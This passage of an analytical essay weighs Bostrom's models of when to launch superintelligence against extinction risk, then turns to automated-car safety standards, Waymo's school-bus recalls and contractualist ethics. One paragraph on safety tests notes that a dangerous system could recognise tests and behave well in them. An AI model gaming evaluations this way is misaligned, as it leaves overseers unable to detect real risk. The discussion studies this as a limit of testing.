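| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| With life also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| With risk aversion as well | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting future years of life at 3% a year cuts the highest risk worth accepting for longer life alone from 97% to less than half that. At this rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years with superintelligence is worth about 33 years today, and a life expectancy of 40 years without it is worth about 18. Superintelligence would therefore make life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable.

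A better quality of life after launch makes waiting less attractive. But launching at once would be best in this case only if the risk were below about 34%, however good life became. Above that level, safety work raises the chance of reaching that better life faster than deaths and discounting lower it.

Bostrom adjusts for risk aversion, pointing out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He therefore counts each additional year as worth a little less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. Those estimates cannot come from people who had centuries of life to gain, so extending them to 1,400 years is a large extrapolation.

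The best wait stays between about 7 and 11 years in all four versions, which supports Bostrom's claim that the general pattern is robust. The pattern is less robust when progress is slow. For a risk of 80% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from 14 years to 76 with discounting, falls to 27 if life is also twice as good, and rises to 32 when risk aversion is added.

### Moving fast, then pausing

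In a more detailed model, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, general AI does not exist yet, and safety researchers have to work with weaker systems. In the second, developers have a system they could deploy but hold it back. They can study the real system, test it in closed environments and use it to speed up safety research. Bostrom expects this to bring rapid progress that soon slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

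He assumes that the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause and at 25% a year for the next year, which roughly halves it. After that it falls at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then at 2%. At the 5% rate, those five years remove only about a quarter of the remaining risk, while people continue to die.

If general AI already existed and later progress ran at the 5% rate, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. These numbers are less informative than they look because they are exactly the times at which Bostrom assumes progress slows down. Across his eight scenarios with seven starting risks each, a pause is best in 44 of the 56 cases, and in 32 of those it ends at one of the three assumed slowdowns. The model therefore gives a good reason to pause while safety research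 is going well, but it cannot be used to predict how long that will last.

The same assumptions can favour reaching general AI faster. Suppose it would normally arrive in ten years, the starting risk is 50%, and safety research lowers that risk by 5% a year until then. If developers could have general AI immediately, their best option in the model would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The risk at launch would be 26%, compared with about 16% if they kept to the normal schedule and then paused for the same 1.3 years. In the model, getting the benefits ten years earlier outweighs the extra risk. If general AI is only five years away and the starting risk is 95% or more, hurrying is no longer the better option.

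Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model. Developers do not at first know how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario where tests help most, they delay the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years after general AI arrives and lower the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, the tests bring the average launch forward by about two years at a slightly higher risk.

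This assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail tests. A system that recognised tests and behaved well in them could pass them even if it were dangerous, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk in today's models. Bostrom himself warns that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants the pause to come late partly because safety work is most productive then, and partly because he fears that an early or badly designed pause could backfire. People might decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one. Work could move to less careful developers or to secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast afterwards. A temporary pause could also become permanent,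 and nobody would ever get the benefits.

Bostrom thinks a pause is least risky when the leading developer uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is only a few months. That might cover the first 3.6 months of fast progress, but not the 1.3 years that is often optimal in his model. A longer pause would require rivals to stop too, through persuasion, government action or an international agreement, and these carry many of the dangers he lists.

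### What Bostrom leaves out

All these models are based on a person-affecting view, meaning here that only the interests of people alive now count. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts the welfare of possible future people, for later work, along with more exotic questions such as the moral status of digital minds. He also writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

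The result depends largely on which ethical view one takes. If only existing people matter and they will soon die anyway, a gamble that might save them looks attractive. In the forum discussion, Oliver Habryka objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom had written earlier in the discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse overall. He considers it one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

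The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) rejects this kind of defence in *Full speed ahead!*, calling the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom make a striking case for haste and then tell anyone who objects that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström fears that policymakers or AI executives will use Bostrom's paper to justify racing ahead, and he criticises Bostrom for never asking whether the public would consent.

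Bostrom states the limits of his argument clearly. The abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), includes the words "person-affecting stance", and his conclusion opens with the same condition. But he does not repeat it in the sentence of the conclusion that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy", and a reader who remembers only that sentence will think he has shown more than he has. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. Bostrom also seems unsure how strongly to put his case. In one version of the paper he writes that it "becomes clear" that building superintelligence reasonably soon would raise individual life expectancy, and in another that it "becomes plausible".

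### Growth against extinction

Economists had already asked how much extinction risk the benefits of AI would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagined a planner who decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. By Bostrom's account, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people as they get richer. The planner also tolerates much more risk if AI helps people live longer.

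In a simplified example, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people at first value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as that multiple is below ten, because a 10% rise in consumption then outweighs a 1% chance of losing everything. The multiple rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them.

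The result depends heavily on how fast satisfaction rises with consumption. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption in economics, the planner stops after 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, rather than in simple proportion to it as in the logarithmic case, the planner stops after four and a half years, at an accumulated risk of about 4%.

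When AI reduces mortality, getting richer does not weaken the case for continuing with AI, because the planner is weighing lives against lives. This helps explain why so much risk is acceptable in Bostrom's models, where most of the benefit comes from extra centuries of life. If superintelligence made people rich but could not stop them ageing, a planner like Jones's might accept a risk of only a few percent.

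Later work brought the two approaches closer together. Bostrom reports that Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include growth without AI and the safety progress that a pause could bring. Aschenbrenner (2020) had argued that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raised the risk for a while, because richer societies spend more on safety and so get through the dangerous period sooner.

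An older model, in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), weighs the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against other threats to humanity that it could help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The rule for when to launch is nearly the same as Bostrom's, but the danger of waiting is the annual risk of some other global catastrophe, which is much lower than the individual risk of dying that Bostrom uses. If the catastrophe risk were 0.2% a year and safety research lowered the danger of AI by 10% a year, it would be time to launch once the risk from AI fell to about 2%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's example. Binder was still surprised that a risk of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors who cared about their own survival would accept even higher risks.

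### Are the assumptions right?

Several critics think Bostrom's models recommend too much haste even if only existing people count. In the forum discussion, some argued that people might live much longer without superintelligence, because ordinary medical research might slow ageing, or narrower AI might help without the dangers of a fully general system. One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough in slowing ageing is.

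Bostrom writes that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them could still expect to be alive. In the worked example, halving the death rate would raise the best wait from 9.5 to about 16 years and lower the risk at launch to about 10%. In his reply, Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity would justify waiting longer, but said it has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that this is another reason to pause late instead of early.

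Some commenters also suggested cryonics, which means preserving people's bodies or brains after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it works, dying before superintelligence arrives might not be permanent. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough for revival, but hardly anyone uses them.

The model's death rate is also too high for short delays, even without medical progress. About 62 million people die each year out of a little over 8 billion, or about 0.75%. Bostrom uses 2.5%, more than three times that rate, because it gives the right average of 40 years of remaining life. But a constant rate means the same risk of death every year, while most people alive today will die several decades from now. Far fewer of them would therefore die during a ten-year delay than in the model.

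The correction matters because the best moment to launch depends on the death rate at that moment. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. If it has reached 1% by the time of launch, the best time to launch in the worked example is after about 18 years instead of 9.5, at a risk of about 8% instead of 19%. Bostrom's advice still holds when the risk is already low. With a starting risk of 5%, launching at once would still be best. But people who think the current risk is high have a stronger reason to wait than his tables suggest, even if they care only about people alive today.

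The rates of safety progress are guesses, as Bostrom more or less acknowledges. Nobody has measured how fast the chance of an AI catastrophe is falling, or whether it is falling. If the starting risk is 50%, the best choice can be to launch immediately or to wait nearly ten years, depending on whether research lowers the risk by 1% or 10% a year, and no experiment can distinguish these rates at present. The risk could even rise for a while if developers improved capabilities faster than safety. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, because he means the models to show general patterns. That is reasonable for a philosophical paper, but developers cannot use those patterns to determine when to launch.

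Critics also called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and one argued that with a lifespan of a million or a billion years, launching immediately would have come out best in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but replied that his fuller models, which include discounting and risk aversion, would not produce that result even with a billion years. The simple timing model would not produce it either. If successful AI made people immortal, the best time to launch in the worked example would be when the risk had fallen to 20% instead of 19.4%, only a few months earlier. Once life after superintelligence is very long, making it longer increases the loss from a failed launch almost as much as the loss from dying while waiting. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the best wait would be about 20 years, and the risk at launch would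 be under 7%.

A further objection is that people care about more than how long and how well they live. Kulveit mentioned that they also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and the world they live in to be one they can understand. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks overriding such preferences, on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want, would be an extreme form of paternalism.

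Bostrom had discussed concern for relatives in the paper, and he expects its effects roughly to cancel, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He replied to Kulveit that most technology is already a black box to people, and that AI might help them understand the world better. He said the wish that the world not end was outside the paper's scope and belonged in the impersonal analysis. That is his weakest answer, because people alive today have this wish, and a model of their interests could include it.

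Even a modest preference for safety would greatly lengthen the best wait before launch in Bostrom's simple timing model. One commenter rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years.

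His models also include no outcome worse than death, so a failed launch can at worst take the years people had left. A commenter, cousin_it, argued that AI could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, especially if it obeyed a few powerful owners. Anyone who considers such servitude worse than death should accept less risk than his formulas allow.

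## The case that a net gain is not enough

The arguments for deployment so far compare totals, such as deaths with and without the car or years of life with and without superintelligence. Koopman and Widen accept this comparison for automated cars but make it one of six conditions that a car has to meet. Doing very well on one condition does not make up for failing another.

In one of their examples, automated cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The example is hypothetical, though Tesla did recall cars in 2022 for not coming to a full stop at stop signs. If human drivers would have killed 100 pedestrians, the automated cars kill 10, so the risk balance is positive. But all 10 deaths have the same cause, which engineers could presumably fix. Comparing the automated cars only with human drivers leaves out a better option,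 the same cars with the fault repaired, which would kill nobody.

This objection is strong because it doesn't require anyone to care less about the 90 people who live. It is weaker when the repair takes time. If the repair took a year and the cars could only be kept in use or withdrawn, withdrawing them would raise pedestrian deaths from 10 back to 100 in the meantime. Koopman treats a car that violates even one condition as unacceptable. Anyone who applies the conditions that strictly has to accept the extra deaths or find a milder remedy than withdrawal.

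### What each condition adds

The risk balance has to compare like with like, including cars of similar age and equipment. A lower total risk also must not come with a higher risk for a vulnerable group, such as children or road workers. A further condition rules out negligent driving and requires good defensive driving.

Koopman and Widen want manufacturers to follow the industry's own safety standards because fatal crashes are too rare for companies to measure their rate before deployment. Other industries whose products can kill people use standards as a main way to show safety in advance, but American carmakers have not had to follow theirs. Companies often complain that standards stifle innovation, but Koopman and Widen argue that these standards leave the choice of technology open and require only that engineers analyse hazards and deal with them. Still, following a standard is evidence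 about a company's process, and even a careful process can produce a car that crashes more often than human drivers do.

The condition that a car pose no unreasonable risk applies to each of its behaviours separately. American regulators consider how useful the product is, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible. In practice they order or prompt recalls for specific faults. Banning a whole vehicle because of its overall crash rate would depart dramatically from that practice.

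Koopman shows why this condition needs to be used together with the risk balance. He imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars have no single fault that a regulator could order the manufacturer to fix, yet the roads could become more dangerous, because most drivers today are older and safer. The stop-sign car has the opposite problem, because it is safer overall but has one obvious defect. Neither test would catch both cars, which is probably the best argument for having more than one.

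The condition on ethics and equity is the loosest. It raises reasonable questions, but a regulator could not use them to decide which cars to reject. Part of it concerns what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where the nearest person takes the blame for a system's failure. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Its software had tracked her badly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The test driver, who was reportedly looking at a phone, received probation after a plea deal, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Koopman and Widen also ask whether companies should be able to hide crash locations as trade secrets, and whether they should test prototypes in poor neighbourhoods, where injured residents are likely to receive less compensation.

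Koopman borrows his general approach from the economist Herbert Simon. The approach, called satisficing, is to set a threshold for each requirement and accept any design that meets them all. A car that meets the threshold for average safety does not have to exceed it. Koopman prefers this to a single weighted score because a score would let a gain for passengers offset running red lights. But thresholds involve trade-offs too. Koopman and Widen want "vanishingly small" amounts of negligent driving, and someone still has to decide how many lives it is worth losing by delaying deployment until engineers achieve that.

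### Why a good record is no defence

Negligence is failing to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. A court decides it from the facts of one event. A driver with a perfect 40-year record who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash is still responsible for it. As Koopman and Widen put it, a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A good record may reduce the penalty, but it doesn't change the verdict.

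They apply this to a case in which a car runs a red light and kills someone on a pedestrian crossing while its passenger sleeps in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer's advertising encourages. The police arrest the passenger. If a person had been driving, many American courts would automatically treat breaking the traffic law without an excuse as negligence. The law is unsettled when a computer is driving.

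Koopman and Widen propose a "reasonable driver" rule, under which a court would hold the computer to the standard it already applies to human drivers, and the manufacturer would be liable for any breach. The German ethics commission preferred product liability, which usually requires the victim to show that the product was defective and can mean hiring experts to examine the software. Under the reasonable-driver rule, the victim would only have to show, for example, that the car ran a red light. Koopman and Widen would allow both kinds of claim, but they think negligence claims are cheaper for ordinary crashes.

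There is also a practical reason to hold manufacturers liable for negligent crashes even when their fleets are safer on average than human drivers. If a manufacturer owed nothing for those crashes, it would have much less financial reason to repair the stop-sign fault.

However, this legal argument is mainly about who pays. A hospital can be liable for one botched operation and stay open, and a regulator could license a car with a positive risk balance while making its manufacturer pay for every negligent crash. Many supporters of the net-benefit argument could accept that, and they disagree with Koopman and Widen only when negligence becomes a reason to keep the car off the road. Very heavy liability could also keep it off the road, because a manufacturer pays for the crashes its cars cause and receives no direct payment for the ones they prevent.

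Avoiding legal blame isn't enough either. Koopman and Widen give an example based on a 2022 crash in California, in which a robotaxi turned left across the path of a speeding car. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car, which was in a turn-only lane, would turn. When the car went straight instead, the robotaxi stopped in front of it, and several people were hurt. The company blamed the other driver, but a careful driver would have waited a few seconds for the car to pass. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated cars to do better than human drivers both in crashes where they are at fault and in crashes overall.

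### When malpractice law favours the machine

In medicine, the law may give too much weight to a machine's average performance. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use them. A hospital that relied on doctors alone would then face a negligence claim when one of them missed a diagnosis.

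Doctors face the most pressure to defer to a diagnostic machine when they disagree with it. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%. A doctor who wrongly overrules the machine has to explain to a court why they ignored a more accurate diagnosis system, while one who wrongly defers can say they followed accepted practice. Deferring is therefore legally safer even when something about the particular patient suggests that the machine is wrong.

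This might help patients at first if Emanuel and colleagues are right that doctors who overrule a more accurate AI tend to worsen its results. Froomkin and colleagues worry more about the long run. If nearly all the diagnoses and treatments in medical databases come from machines, a machine that consistently misreads one set of symptoms may never generate the data that would expose its error. They call this a diagnostic monoculture. Fewer doctors would also train in specialties that machines had taken over, even though future machines would still need human experts to produce some of their training data.

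Froomkin and colleagues propose making meaningful participation by a doctor part of the legal standard of care. They admit that this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both the doctor and the machine. It could also harm some patients, if doctors overrule the machine when it is right. They would accept some loss of accuracy now to guard against errors that nobody could detect later, but they cannot say how likely those errors are.

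### Waymo and the school buses

American regulators have already dealt with a self-driving car that had a good average safety record but a recurring fault. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict the movements of other road users. The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of buses. After the update, the software would sometimes classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which records no collisions from the fault.

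The fault did not change Waymo's measured risk balance, because passing a bus without hitting anyone adds no injuries to the count. NHTSA still opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. That mileage is reassuring when comparing averages, but NHTSA inferred from it that similar incidents had probably happened before.

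By 20 November the Austin school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five violations came after Waymo had reported that updates were in place, although Waymo was still installing its fix until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop its cars from driving between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. until it solved the problem.

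Waymo's later figures for Austin imply that meeting that demand would have added nearly three injury crashes for every million miles shifted from its cars to average human drivers. The district could reply that its job is to protect children getting on and off buses, and that a lower injury rate across the city does not make Waymo's cars safe at bus stops.

Waymo did not rely on its average safety record either. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. In the statement announcing the recall, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company cited twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers.

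The problem continued after the recall. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes an incident on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

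The Waymo did not do especially badly compared with the surrounding traffic. But one repair can change thousands of Waymos at once, which a regulator cannot do with five separate drivers. That is a good reason to hold the machine to a stricter standard, provided the repair works. In this case a person gave the wrong answer, so the repair would have to include the remote staff or make the car rely on them less.

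The NTSB has since added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

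Two other recalls in 2026 show that a company can respond to a defect without withdrawing its cars. NHTSA warned that Waymo's cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and Waymo limited their use in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA also gave notice that the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and Waymo restricted freeway driving. Restrictions like these preserve most of the net gain while keeping the cars out of situations they handle badly.

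### "Careful and competent"

NHTSA mostly acts after a car is on the road, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Authorities elsewhere check more in advance. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to audits of how they manage safety, and keep monitoring the cars after deployment. UN News (2026) reports that the cars must also match or exceed a competent human driver. A car that meets this standard can therefore still fail the regulation's other requirements.

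Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer with the cars than without them. The second aim is close to a positive risk balance. The draft principles in the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) add that cars should obey traffic laws, interact safely with emergency services and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" allows for some increase, whereas a 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face more harm at all.

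The government rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain are too small to show statistically whether a car meets such a target, and collision figures arrive only after the minister has to decide. The government also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent", partly because nobody has defined one and partly because it would delay the safety benefits. It therefore treats delay as a reason not to set a higher standard, but still keeps the other conditions.

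Under the draft, officials would judge a car mainly by how it behaves, such as whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test for automated lane-keeping, based on a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. The British government assumes that cars that behave this way will also crash less. This assumption is plausible for general skill, but a short driving test could easily miss a rare fault. An examiner who saw a Waymo stop correctly for one school bus would have learned little about whether it would drive off too soon at the next one.

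### How much safer do people want machines to be?

Surveys suggest that many people want more than a small improvement in safety. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people for a study published in 2019. Different respondents saw different levels of traffic risk and said whether they would accept them. The researchers then compared the answers for self-driving and human-driven cars, rather than asking directly how much safer a self-driving car should be. Koopman and Widen report that the results implied self-driving cars would be tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable if they were about a hundred times as safe.

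Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times safer by that measure, and its 95% reduction in serious crashes makes them about 20 times safer. If its record on deaths turns out to be similar, Waymo would pass the lower threshold but not the higher one.

British opinion is harder to express as a multiple. In a government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted more safety, while others doubted that the cars could meet even this standard. People who answer consultations are rarely typical of the public. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues held six workshops in three places for the government. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than average driving. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that requiring more than careful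 and competent driving could significantly increase support for the cars.

People who make the net-benefit argument reply that such demands would lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 37,000 people a year. Replacing them all with cars five times safer would reduce deaths to 7,400, saving 29,600 lives a year. Cars a hundred times safer would reduce deaths to 370, saving another 7,030. Waiting for the safest cars would therefore give up about four-fifths of their benefit each year until they arrived. Manufacturers can also keep improving cars already on the road.

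The demands may also partly reflect bias. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attribute them to a general distrust of algorithms and to people's tendency to think they drive better than average. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* also reports that 92% of its sample underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. People who underestimate the danger of driving will see less reason to accept a machine that reduces it.

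Some demands for a large safety margin are reasonable. The margin protects sober drivers, who are already safer than average, and leaves room for errors in the estimate. Explaining how badly people drive may not persuade many people. DG Cities found that messages about the cars' own safety features worked better than messages about human error.

The counter-reply is that ignoring public expectations can also lead to deaths. Cruise, a robotaxi company that competed with Waymo, suspended operations after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. If a scandal over stop signs set off the kind of backlash that Kalra feared and kept safer cars off the road for years, that delay could lead to far more deaths than spending a few months repairing the fault first.

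Koopman imagines a switch to automated cars that reduces American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000. Everyone who still dies is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to care much more about the 10,000 children than the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks they would be right. But the example combines lawbreaking with a huge rise in child deaths, so it can't show how much people would object to the lawbreaking alone. The stop-sign case is a better test of that, because pedestrian deaths fall.

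The argument from trust is also closer to the net-benefit argument than it looks. It replaces a count of today's deaths with a longer-term count that includes the effects of a backlash. Someone who cares only about total harm could accept it, and would drop the extra conditions if the public stopped objecting. The case against negligence does not depend on public opinion. A pedestrian hit by a car that ran a red light has a claim against its manufacturer even if everyone else is happy with the car.

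## Who gains and who is harmed

Justifying deployment by a positive risk balance means weighing one person's survival against another person's death. In section 1.6 of its report, on programming cars for unavoidable crashes, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) considered whether this is permissible. It began with a 2006 judgment by the Federal Constitutional Court on a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes. The court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments.

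The Commission followed the court but thought that programming a car was different, because whoever writes the software does not know who will be hurt in a crash years later. The Commission could therefore defend software that minimises the number of victims. If such software lowers everyone's risk equally, then before any crash it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later fails to protect. The Commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers everyone's overall risk.

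The comparison does not apply at the moment of the crash, when the Commission bans offsetting lives against one another. But its members could not agree about cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. Rule 9 also protects bystanders from those who create traffic risks.

The vaccination argument depends on lowering risk "in equal measure". It would not cover a car that made driving much safer but walking slightly more dangerous, even if the car saved many lives.

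### Chances beforehand and victims afterwards

In 2013 the philosopher Patrick Lin objected that safer cars would trade some lives for others. Halving America's 32,000 annual road deaths might mean saving 20,000 people while causing 4,000 new deaths. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) agree that a liberal state may not violate one person's basic rights for the benefit of others, however many benefit, and they do not rest their reply on the net saving of 16,000 lives. Instead, they deny that introducing safer cars violates anyone's rights in this way.

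They argue that a decision is in someone's interest if it improves their chances at the time, whatever happens later. A traveller who takes a plane because it is safer than a boat has chosen well even if the plane crashes. Similarly, a modern glued-in windscreen may occasionally delay a rescue long enough for someone to bleed to death, but having one was still in that person's interest. By the same reasoning, the cars were in the interest of Lin's 4,000 new victims if they lowered those people's risk along with everyone else's.

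This defence fails if the risk rises for some identifiable group. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say this could be a major ethical problem but do not offer a solution.

Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) uses contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, to compare the claims of people whose interests conflict. Under this theory, an act is right if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death. The best option is the one that minimizes the strongest complaint any one person would have.

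*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. A third saves 999,000 children but does not work for the other 1,000, whose names everyone knows.

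Frick judges complaints ex ante, by each child's prospects before the vaccination. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The second vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child, so a doctor who cared about only one of them, whichever one it was, would choose it. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctor can tell each family that the choice was in their child's best interest. Nobody could honestly say that about the third vaccine to the 1,000 named children.

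On the ex post view, people's complaints depend on a policy's foreseeable outcomes. Some child will almost certainly die from the virus after receiving the second vaccine, and that child's complaint is far stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so on this view the first vaccine is the right one. Scanlon originally took this view, as Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, but Rüger reports that Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick.

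Rüger thinks Frick gives too much weight to ignorance. In one of his examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which has weaker glass than the rest. Someone must choose whether the villain shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, disfiguring the people inside and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view supports shooting at the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why hiding who is in that box should make it right to kill them.

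That is a serious problem for Frick, but a smaller one for the case for safer cars. In the vaccine and box examples, the alternative to someone's death is a lesser injury to others. When a regulator keeps a safer car off the road, the alternative is other people's deaths. A new victim can complain that they died because the regulator approved the car, but someone else could make an equally strong complaint if the regulator had refused. The ex post view therefore makes new deaths hard to justify for the sake of convenience, but much easier to justify when the same policy prevents more deaths. A critic could still reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

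The choice of view also affects what a company owes its victims. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. If ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, about ten will be injured. The ex ante view allows air travel because each person's risk is tiny, but Endörfer argues that it then supports compensation only for that risk, which would be one dollar for an injury valued at $1 million. On the ex post view, the farmer has a claim for the whole loss, and compensation can justify flights that the view would otherwise seem to forbid.

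*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a compromise, *objective* ex ante contractualism, which discounts complaints for real chance but not for ignorance. This could matter for defects that nobody has noticed yet. If a car's software always fails to detect people in wheelchairs, they are already in danger, and it would be strange to give their complaint less weight because the engineers never checked. But real chance is not always easy to distinguish from ignorance, and Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist at all.

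### When one group's risk rises

In a hypothetical city of a million people, 800,000 travel by car and the other 200,000 only walk. Human drivers kill 100 people a year, and everyone faces the same risk. The city could replace the drivers with one of three types of automated car.

| | Human drivers | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among car users | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Deaths among pedestrians | 20 | 24 | 36 | 20 |
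| Total deaths | 100 | 64 | 76 | 70 |
| Annual risk to a car user, per 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Annual risk to a pedestrian, per 100,000 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 10 |

All three cars have a positive risk balance. Whether the city may introduce them depends on which of the following tests it applies:

| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm must fall | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
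| Smallest individual complaint, ex ante | Allowed, unless Car C is available | Rejected | Allowed |
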